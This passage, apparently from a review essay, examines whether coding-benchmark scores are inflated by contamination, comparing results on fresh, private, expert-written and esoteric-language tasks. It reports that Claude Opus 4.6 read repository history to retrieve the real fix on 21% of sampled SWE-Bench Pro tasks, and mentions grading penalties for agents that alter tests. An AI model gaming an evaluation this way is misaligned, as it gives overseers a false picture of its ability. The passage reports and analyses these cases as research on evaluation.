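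Scores on fresh contest problems have since risen a great deal. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, tested 24 open models on LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. In Python, the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 27.5% of them and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1%. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, so it should not have seen the problems. (A Qwen3 model scored slightly higher, at 74.0%, but came out in July 2025 and could have seen them.)

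GPT-OSS-120B solved only 56.0% of the problems at its low reasoning setting, which makes it reason for less time before answering. Its training and anything it memorized are the same at both settings, so the extra 15 points at the higher setting must come from working on the problems for longer.

### Collecting new tasks from software projects

Contest problems come with a date and a set of tests. Repository tasks take more work, because someone has to get an old version of each project running. For SWE-bench, people did this by hand. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the process so that they could keep adding recent tasks:

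1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a single issue, that changed the tests and that affected no more than 15 files. About 153,400 remained.
2. An AI model read each project's installation instructions and wrote a recipe for setting it up. If the set-up failed, the model read the error messages and tried to correct the recipe. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
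3. Software ran the tests with and without the gold patch and filtered the tasks much as in SWE-bench.
4. A second AI model, trained on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified, labelled each task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

The result was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The researchers chose 294 of these, from 169 projects, for the benchmark.

The model's labels are a poor substitute for human screening. They matched those of human reviewers on the clarity of an issue 79% of the time, no better than giving every issue the more common label. On the fairness of tests they matched 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the more common label. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

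SWE-bench-Live uses a similar process on better-known projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers collected 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, each with over 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). An AI agent installs each project and runs its tests. Old software often breaks with newer versions of the packages it depends on, so the researchers let the agent install only versions that existed at the time of the issue. They also ran the tests several times and removed tasks with inconsistent results.

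### The gap to SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues found that the same combinations of agent and model consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench. They suggest that models may be overfitting to the older benchmark. But the first SWE-bench-Live tasks date from January 2024 to April 2025, and the training data of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran to late 2024, so about two thirds of the tasks were older than its cutoff. The comparison therefore reflects how well known the tasks were more than how new they were.

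SWE-rebench allows a stricter comparison, because it has a separate set of tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues set the scores of seven open models on this set against their scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 38% |
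| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 35% |

The March version of DeepSeek scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but slightly lower on the new tasks. On another SWE-rebench set, from January 2025, it was 2.6 points ahead. Across the two sets its lead was about 1 point, so most of its improvement on SWE-bench Verified did not show up on newer tasks. Something specific to SWE-bench, such as training on its tasks or similar ones, would explain this.

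Chance could also explain it. The published figures imply that the March and April set has 105 tasks, which gives a score of 21% a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The paper's error estimates, of about 1 point, cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The choice of tasks can change a score by several points even when all of them are new to the model. GPT-4.1, which has a June 2024 cutoff, scored 31.1% on the January tasks and 26.7% on those from March and April.

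The larger DeepSeek gaps are well beyond chance, but they needn't come from memorisation. SWE-bench Verified uses human-screened tasks from 12 popular projects, while SWE-rebench uses automatically screened tasks from many little-known ones. A model may have learned a lot about Django in training without memorising a particular fix, and it may fail a new task because the tests are unfair. Testing models on recent issues from the original 12 projects, screened the same way as the originals, would remove both differences.

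### The 2026 leaderboard

SWE-rebench now publishes a new set of tasks every month. Its latest leaderboard, dated April (SWE-rebench, 2026), covers 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 65.3%.

The makers of SWE-bench ran many of the same models that month, in mini-SWE-agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the run because the scores did not come from the developers themselves. The SWE-bench Verified figures below come from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026):

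| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% | 23.3 |

These gaps are only a rough guide, because the two groups used different scaffolds and, for GPT-5.2, different reasoning settings. On the February tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% in SWE-rebench's own scaffold but 58.4% in Claude Code, which sometimes stopped to ask a question when nobody was there to answer it. With 57 new tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points, so a 10-point gap for one model falls within it. All seven models did worse, but because they attempted the same 57 tasks, this is weaker evidence than seven independent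 results would be.

The gaps for MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are about twice as large as the others. Heavier exposure to SWE-bench could explain this, but one month's tasks are too few to tell. On the December 2025 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6%, slightly more than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. In February, it solved 68.4% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, almost as many as Opus 4.6 (70.2%), though it was less reliable from one attempt to the next.

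Scores also depend heavily on how the organisers present the tasks. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February tasks. Between the two months, the organisers removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt and dropped demonstrations from the instructions. For some tasks, they also began to supply the names and inputs of functions that the tests call. The tasks changed too, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. But Kimi's score would have been 33 points below its SWE-bench Verified score in January, and was 12 points below it in February. Much of January's apparent penalty for new problems may have come from the step limit and unstated function names.

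Some of the remaining gap may come from broken tasks. Together, the models on the leaderboard solved 72.5% of the October 2025 tasks, even though each model had five attempts at each task. The rest may have been too hard for every model, or their tests may have rejected correct solutions. Without an expert audit like those of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, we don't know what score a perfect programmer could get.

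The April leaderboard is also older than the models that now lead on SWE-bench Verified. Seven models scored 95% or more on Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard, and none of them appears on SWE-rebench's February list. The 2026 gaps therefore apply to models that scored in the seventies on SWE-bench Verified.

### How new a new problem is

Comparing scores before and after a cutoff date relies on the problems on either side being equally hard. Roberts and colleagues compared the problems' difficulty ratings and the tags for the methods they require, and found no significant change across the cutoff. But the median length of the inputs in the public Codeforces tests rose from 18 characters to 38, while in the hidden tests it rose only from 21 to 27. Longer inputs don't necessarily make a problem harder, but they show that problems with similar ratings can differ in other ways.

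Training cutoffs are inexact. OpenAI said that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff, and developers often continue to train a model on newer material before they release it. Using only problems published after the model's release is safer, but leaves fewer problems. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix for even a recent problem. SWE-rebench turned off web search for Claude Code and Codex. Junie, another agent, had no such setting, so the organisers checked by hand that it had not relied on web pages other than the task's original GitHub repository. Exempting the repository is a weakness, because it contains the real fix.

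A new problem may also need only familiar methods. One LiveCodeBench problem gives a list of numbers and asks for the combined count of all the numbers that appear most often. For `[1, 3, 3, 4, 4]` the answer is 4, because 3 and 4 both appear twice. The solution is very similar to a program that counts words. A model that solves this problem hasn't memorised the answer, but it has probably seen hundreds of similar programs. Fresh problems can still help detect contamination, but a good score on them doesn't show how a model would handle a problem that needs an unfamiliar method.

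Problems also stop being fresh as newer models are trained on later data. In December 2025, SWE-bench-Live (2025) added results for Claude 4.5 with a warning that the model might have seen the answers, since its training data ran to July 2025. SWE-bench-Live adds 50 new tasks a month to its full benchmark but has frozen two smaller sets so that scores remain comparable over time. Those frozen sets will age as SWE-bench did. Using only the newest tasks avoids this but leaves very small samples, such as the 57 tasks in SWE-rebench's February set.

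SWE-rebench's tasks are public too. By June 2026, the collection had 860 tasks in monthly sets (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). The researchers also released their original 21,336 tasks for training coding agents. The same software collected these and the monthly tasks, so if a model is trained on the original tasks, the following month's tasks will be new to it but will closely resemble the ones it trained on.

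### Contests with unseen problems

Problems from live contests are more certain to be new, because the organisers keep them secret until the start. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems. The best human team solved eleven. OpenAI reported that its models solved all twelve under the same time limit, with GPT-5 solving eleven and an unreleased model solving the hardest. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no student team solved.

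A month earlier, OpenAI's entry in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers, had reached a gold-medal score and would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants. Its entry the year before had finished around the middle. Neither contamination nor weak tests can account for results like these, because the problems were new and contest tests are usually thorough.

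These successes came only a few months after much worse results. In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder benchmark that olympiad medallists helped to create, reported that the best model without outside tools solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones. The hard problems are rated above 3,000 on the Codeforces scale, where a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating. In February 2026, Google reported a rating of 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark. By the usual formula, that gives it about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and a lower chance on harder ones. Models have improved further since then, so the 2025 score of zero doesn't show what they can do now.

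The contest results are weaker evidence of how well models handle everyday programming. A contest problem fits on a page, states every requirement and has an exact test for success, while many repository tasks have none of these advantages. Companies can also use far more computing power on a contest than a customer would on a routine bug. In OpenAI's olympiad entry, for example, several models produced answers and the system selected which ones to submit.

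## Newly written and private tasks

Contest problems are new, but they resemble only a small part of programming. Researchers can also write new problems in the style of an existing benchmark, or take tasks from code that its owners never published. A model can't have memorised the answers to such tasks, whatever its training cutoff. The difficulty is making the new tasks neither easier nor harder than the old ones.

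### New problems in the style of HumanEval

The closest held-out match to HumanEval is a set of 161 new Python problems from *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024). People with contest experience wrote the problems. They could take ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online but could not copy exercises. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. One accepted problem is to write a function that runs a recursive function and counts how often the recursive function calls itself.

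All 28 models did worse on the new problems, by 33 points on average. These are some of them:

| Model | HumanEval | New problems | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 34% | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 42 |
| Command R+ | 65% | 22% | 43 |

(The paper describes the largest falls as "43%", but these are percentage points. Command R+ lost two thirds of its score.)

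Much of the drop in scores comes from difficulty, because the writers had to find problems that a strong model from Cohere, the researchers' employer, could not solve. This requirement may have lowered the scores of Cohere's own models, such as Command R+, more than those of other models if they shared that model's weaknesses. Claude 2 had the same HumanEval score as Command R+, but its score dropped 12 points less.

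Comparing two models with similar HumanEval scores partly controls for difficulty, because both are tested on the same new problems. Mistral Large and GPT-4o were 2 points apart on HumanEval and 13 points apart on the new set, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Mistral Large may have had more exposure to HumanEval or similar exercises. GPT-4o may also have been better at programming, with HumanEval too easy to show the difference.

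Matton and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on matching the two sets. They added evol-instruct, a public collection of about 110,000 programming requests with answers, to the training data of a Command R model. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on the new problems did not change. The new set has only 161 problems, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Still, the result fits the pattern in LiveCodeBench, where tuned models did well on HumanEval and poorly on contest problems.

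It is less clear what the model had learned. Many requests in evol-instruct closely resemble HumanEval problems, and some paraphrase them. The extra training could therefore have taught the model a narrow skill, exposed it to some of the answers, or both. Leaks would be hard to avoid, as a search of GitHub found the text of each HumanEval problem at least 43 times.

### Why scores are lower on SWE-Bench Pro

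For repository tasks, the usual comparison is between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced as a harder successor. R&D World (2026) gives these scores from Anthropic's own reports:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Fall in points | Rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 | 4 times as many |
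| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 2.7 times as many |

Fable 5 lost fewer points, but its failure rate grew more. Which model held up better depends on the measure.

This gap is a rather poor measure of how far SWE-bench Verified inflates scores, because exposure is only one of several differences between the two benchmarks. Michels and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a sign of that inflation, and Morph, a company that sells coding tools and access to AI models, calls it "the cleanest measure of how much Verified overstates capability".

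The average gold patch in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across about four files, compared with 11 lines, usually in one file, in SWE-bench Verified. Almost a third of the Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and models at first tended to do worse in JavaScript and TypeScript. The overly strict tests identified by OpenAI's audit also lower scores.

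Models have probably had less exposure to SWE-Bench Pro than to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI described SWE-bench Verified as "increasingly contaminated" in February 2026, and models could recall less of SWE-Bench Pro. Its designers chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, hoping to discourage AI companies from training on them. These licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. But the code is still on public websites, where companies can collect it regardless of the licence.

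Results on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the repaired version of the benchmark, suggest that faulty tasks explain a large part of the gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on it, slightly higher than its 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, although the scaffolds differed and the model may have trained on the public fixes. The repaired tasks still require long changes in several languages, so neither length nor language can be lowering this model's score much.

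### Public and private code

SWE-Bench Pro allows a better comparison between public and private tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, its 1,865 tasks fall into three groups: 731 public tasks, 858 unpublished tasks from other open-source projects, and 276 tasks from the private codebases of 18 startups. The same company prepared all three groups in the same way, so the public and private tasks should be more alike than tasks from two separate benchmarks.

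The table shows two models from the launch in September 2025 and four newer ones. The newer models all ran in mini-SWE-agent on both splits, and their private scores come from Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboard:

| Model | Public split | Private split | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 9% |
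| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 16% |

The newer models' score drops have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance.

Other pairs of scores from the two leaderboards can mislead. In the original runs, GPT-5's scores on the public and private splits were 8 points apart. Morph lists scores 27 points apart, 41.8% on the public split and 14.9% on the private one, because its public figure comes from a later run with looser limits.

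Private code may be harder to work on than open-source code. A startup's code may have sparse documentation and odd conventions, and outsiders can't check whether its tests are fair. Models may also do better on open-source projects because the code was in their training data, even if the particular fix was not.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 help to separate these explanations from exposure to the benchmark, because both came out before SWE-Bench Pro. They may have been trained on code from the public projects, but they could not have been trained on the finished benchmark. If newer models had gained a lot from training on the benchmark, the gap between public and private scores should have widened since.

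Whether the gap between public and private scores has widened depends on the measure. The average gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, but the average relative drop shrank from 29% to 18%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) allow a fairer comparison between weak and strong models. At launch, the odds were 1.4 times as high on the public split as on the private one for Claude Opus 4.1, and 1.7 times as high for GPT-5. For the four newer models, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 1.9, and the average is about 1.5 in both periods. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign here that exposure to the benchmark has inflated public scores much.

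The differences between models are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on public code and trailed it by 4 on private code. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a general difference in difficulty wouldn't reverse their order. GPT-5.4 may have had more exposure to the public projects, or Claude may be better suited to the kind of code startups write. Chance could also explain much of the reversal.

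Cheating is a less likely explanation for the gap between public and private scores. Morph reports that mini-SWE-agent used to let agents read a project's full history, which contained the real fix. A user found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21% of a sample of 100 tasks. If this had raised scores only on the public split, Opus 4.6 should have the largest gap, but it has the smallest. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hid the history and blocked access to GitHub for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Opus 4.6 still scored 56.7%, higher than its 51.9% on Scale's leaderboard, although the scaffold was different.

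The 858 unpublished tasks from open-source projects would make an even better control, because they come from the same kind of code as the public tasks. A gap between scores on these two groups would be much stronger evidence of exposure to the published benchmark, but Scale does not publish scores for the unpublished group. Even unpublished tasks are not entirely secret. Matton and colleagues point out that a company that runs its model as an online service receives the problems whenever someone tests the model.

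### From 23% to 80% in eight months

OpenAI notes that the best score on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 89.9%, according to Morph. This rise could mean that models improved quickly, or that developers had begun to train on the public tasks.

Looser limits, rather than better models, probably account for about 13 points of the 57-point rise. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when the benchmark came out and 36.3% on an early results page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns per task.

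The two ends of the comparison also used different scaffolds. The 23.3% comes from Scale's own test, while the 80.3% comes from Anthropic, which reported it for Claude Mythos 5. CAIS measured how much this can matter by running several models in a plain command-line scaffold:

| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, OpenAI's Codex software | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
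| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

The reported score was 16 points higher than the plain-scaffold score for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 7 points higher for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 3 points lower. A developer's own scaffold can raise scores a great deal, but it may not raise them at all.

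The private split gives the best evidence that models improved. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the best score in Scale's own tests rose 38 points on the public split (from 23.3% to 61.5%) and 34 points on the private split (from 17.8% to 51.5%). Looser limits and a new scaffold probably raised both scores, but training on the public tasks can't directly explain the rise on private code, which was nearly as large.

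No such check exists for the rise from about 60% to 90%. Scale's leaderboards have no scores for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5, and these newer models had more opportunity to train on the public tasks. Some of their success must also come from memorized or guessed details that the broken tasks leave out.

Results on another benchmark, APEX-SWE, suggest that much of the later improvement is real as well. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the expert-written tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, a gap of 20 points with a margin of error of about 9. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 led by only 11 points. If it had mainly memorised SWE-Bench Pro, its lead should have been smaller on different tasks. Mercor makes APEX-SWE and benefits from interest in it, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour one Claude model over another.

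### Tasks that experts write from scratch

Most repository benchmarks reuse published code changes. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance experts, write new ones for codebases they chose and knew well. Each engineer wrote a change request, solved it, and wrote a grader for other solutions. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public.

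The final benchmark has 100 tasks written by 17 engineers, covering 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private. The projects are public, so a model's training data may include their code, but not the solutions.

A solution can earn partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, most of which are automatic tests of what the program does. The basic score is

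w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where c is how well the solution meets a criterion, from 0 to 1, and w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. Two further rules can lower the score. If the solution fails a criterion that its author considers essential, the score can't exceed a cap, such as 0.60. On 14 tasks, breaking certain basic rules, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, reduces the score to zero. Suppose a solution meets criteria worth 0.85. It would score 0.85 normally, 0.60 if it failed an essential criterion with that cap, and zero if the agent had altered tests that it was supposed to leave alone.

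Each model had five attempts at every task (Gemini has no valid result for one of them):

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are effectively tied, with a difference of 3.6 points (95% interval −1.4 to 9.7). GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, earning full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra.

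The average scores aren't comparable with those on SWE-bench, which gives no partial credit. The nearest equivalent is the share of attempts that earned full credit, which was 27% for Opus 5.5. In Liu and Han's tests, it scored 94% on the general pool of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Exposure may explain little of this difference, because the new tasks are much longer and Vrdoljak and colleagues selected them because they are difficult for current models.

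The graders may also reject some correct solutions. The benchmark's makers checked that the grader accepted a valid alternative to the reference solution for 35 of the tasks, but not for the other 65. However, the makers also discarded and repeated attempts that ran out of steps or output space, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. Many of those attempts would have scored badly, so this rule may have raised both models' results slightly.

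Models do not always score this low on new tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks whose solutions never became part of the public projects. Four of the models in the table above, including Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score between 71% and 73% on it. Those scores would be hard to explain if the models were mostly recalling published fixes.

Scores are lower again in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), where the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of tasks from private company code. The benchmark has only ten tasks. Specific Labs also licenses private company code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public code is not enough.

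### Whether gains carry over

If a higher benchmark score reflects better programming in general, the model should also improve on other coding tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, using seven small open models that other groups had tuned on repairs like those in SWE-bench. They compared each tuned model with the original on LiveCodeBench and on three tests using code from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the Django tests, a model had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one.

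The seven models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, their scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in ten. Three of the tuned models show the pattern:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, original | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| Tuned as SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 66.6% | 55.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
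| Tuned as Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 23.0% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 61.0% |
| Tuned as DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2% | 67.7% | 44.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |

(DeepSWE-Preview is a model and has no connection with the DeepSWE benchmark.)

Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each model had one attempt at each of 359 Django tasks. Two of the tuned models also sometimes ignored the required answer format, which explains some of the worst results. But the direction of the changes is fairly consistent. Six of the seven models became worse at repairing functions, even though SWE-bench tests code repair, and six became slightly better at writing functions.

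Tuning may have taught the models how to work as agents. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write 64% of the missing Django functions but solved only 7% of SWE-bench Verified. It evidently knew a good deal about programming but may have been poor at searching a project, running commands and submitting a patch. Tuning could teach those skills, but the Django tests had no scaffold, so the models couldn't use them there. Agent skills are useful, so the SWE-bench gains shouldn't be dismissed, but they aren't evidence that the models write better code.

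Shibaev and colleagues then tuned two Qwen models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six tuned models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

These results may not apply to the leading models, which large developers train on many kinds of task at once. Tuning a small model on one kind of task can easily damage its other abilities. Shibaev and colleagues accept that improvements across a broad range of benchmarks are stronger evidence of general progress. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro's private split and the results on APEX-SWE are evidence of that sort.

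### What a shared factor shows

Shibaev and colleagues define general coding capability as a shared factor that would explain why models that do well on one coding task tend to do well on others. Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale by estimating a capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Epoch AI has also found that a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. A second dimension distinguishes models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

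A strong shared factor in benchmark scores is evidence that benchmarks measure more than tricks specific to each one, because memorising one benchmark would do little to raise scores on unrelated ones. But developers often train for many popular benchmarks at once, which could raise those scores together without improving performance on other work as much. The evidence is therefore stronger when it includes tasks that developers have not seen.

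A shared factor also can't show whether scores are too high. In the data from Matton and colleagues, HumanEval scores predicted quite well which of the 28 models would do better on the new Python problems (the correlation is 0.92), yet every model scored lower on the new problems. If contamination had raised every model's HumanEval score by the same amount, the correlation would have been just as high.

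A high overall correlation also doesn't help much in choosing between models of similar strength, because it comes largely from the contrast between weak and strong models. The six models in that study that scored 73% to 75% on HumanEval ranged from 30% to 42% on the new problems. Results differ even more between the two sets of expert-written repository tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are within a point of each other on DeepSWE but 35 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Partial credit, different scaffolds and the selection of harder tasks may account for some of that difference.

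## Unfamiliar programming languages and rules

When a new task stays in Python, as the rewritten HumanEval problems did, a model can still use what it knows about the language. Researchers can remove that advantage by keeping the algorithm and changing the language or one of its rules. A model that understands the algorithm should still be able to implement it if it can learn the new rules from a description.

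### A Python that counts from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models to write in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In ThonPy, `"qrstu"[4]` gives `t` instead of `u`. Real languages such as MATLAB and R also count from 1.

GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 87.4% to 68.2% under the new rule. The ordinary Python solution still passes on 111 of the 164 problems. On the other 53, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The published figures imply that its score on the 111 also fell, from about 90% to 81%, perhaps because it changed code that didn't need changing.

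A model might fail because it hasn't understood the rule. Wu and colleagues checked this with simple questions like the one about `"qrstu"`. GPT-4 got 78% right, or 91% when told to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model got at most 26% and 37%, so their lower scores in ThonPy are weak evidence of whether they could have applied a rule they understood.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine some general reasoning with behavior tied to the usual conditions. They suspect that people would also make mistakes when short of time, but would get the answer right if they could revise it. GPT-4 could not run its code, and programmers usually catch such mistakes by running theirs.

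A failure under changed rules can also have a narrow cause. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) traces models' failures on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet to trouble with counting positions in a list. ThonPy changes how positions are counted.

### A small program in Brainfuck

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) replaces the whole language with five esoteric ones, which people mostly invent as puzzles, jokes or experiments. The best known is Brainfuck, which has eight commands and a row of memory cells, each holding a small number. `>` and `<` move one cell right or left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero.

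This Python program reads two digits, such as `34`, and prints their sum:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

A Brainfuck program that does the same is:

```
,>,<[->+<]++++++[->--------<]>.
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `,>,` | Reads the two digits into the first and second cells, as character codes (`3` is 51 and `4` is 52) |
| `<[->+<]` | Goes back to the first cell and moves its contents into the second, one at a time, which gives 103 |
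| `++++++[->--------<]` | Subtracts 8 from the second cell six times, which gives 55, the code for `7` |
| `>.` | Prints the second cell |

The Brainfuck program works only if the sum is below 10. For `57` it prints `<`, the character with code 60. The benchmark includes a harder version with longer and negative numbers, where a Brainfuck solution has to handle every digit, carry and minus sign explicitly.

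### Eighty problems in five languages

The other four languages are just as odd. Befunge-98 puts its commands on a grid, and the program can run across it in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that apply to other functions. A Shakespeare program is written as a play, and its flattering and insulting adjectives determine the numbers. GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, and between 11 and 125 for each of the other four.

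The 80 problems range from printing a greeting to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Each has six tests, and a program has to pass them all. Sharma and Chopra gave five models a description of the problem and documentation for the language, and tried five methods:

- The model gives one answer.
- The model sees three worked examples and then gives one answer.
- The model sees what the interpreter (the software that runs the program) reported, and revises its program for up to five rounds.
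- A second copy of the model also comments on the errors between rounds.
- The work passes between a planner, a coder and a critic, again for up to five rounds.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best result in any of the rare languages was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, where it solved 9 problems (11.2%) with interpreter feedback. In the rare languages, models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set, and no model solved any in Whitespace.

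Sharma and Chopra report that the worked examples added 0.8 points on average. Their results table implies an even smaller gain, from 26 to 31 solved out of 2,000 combinations of model, language and problem.

These low scores are slightly suspicious because, according to the paper's own list, the three examples given in each language were among the benchmark's 80 problems. A model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying them, yet 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language scored lower. Either the researchers handled those problems differently, or the models failed to reproduce programs they had been given. The second explanation would suggest trouble with the output format more than with reasoning.

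### Invalid programs and wrong ones

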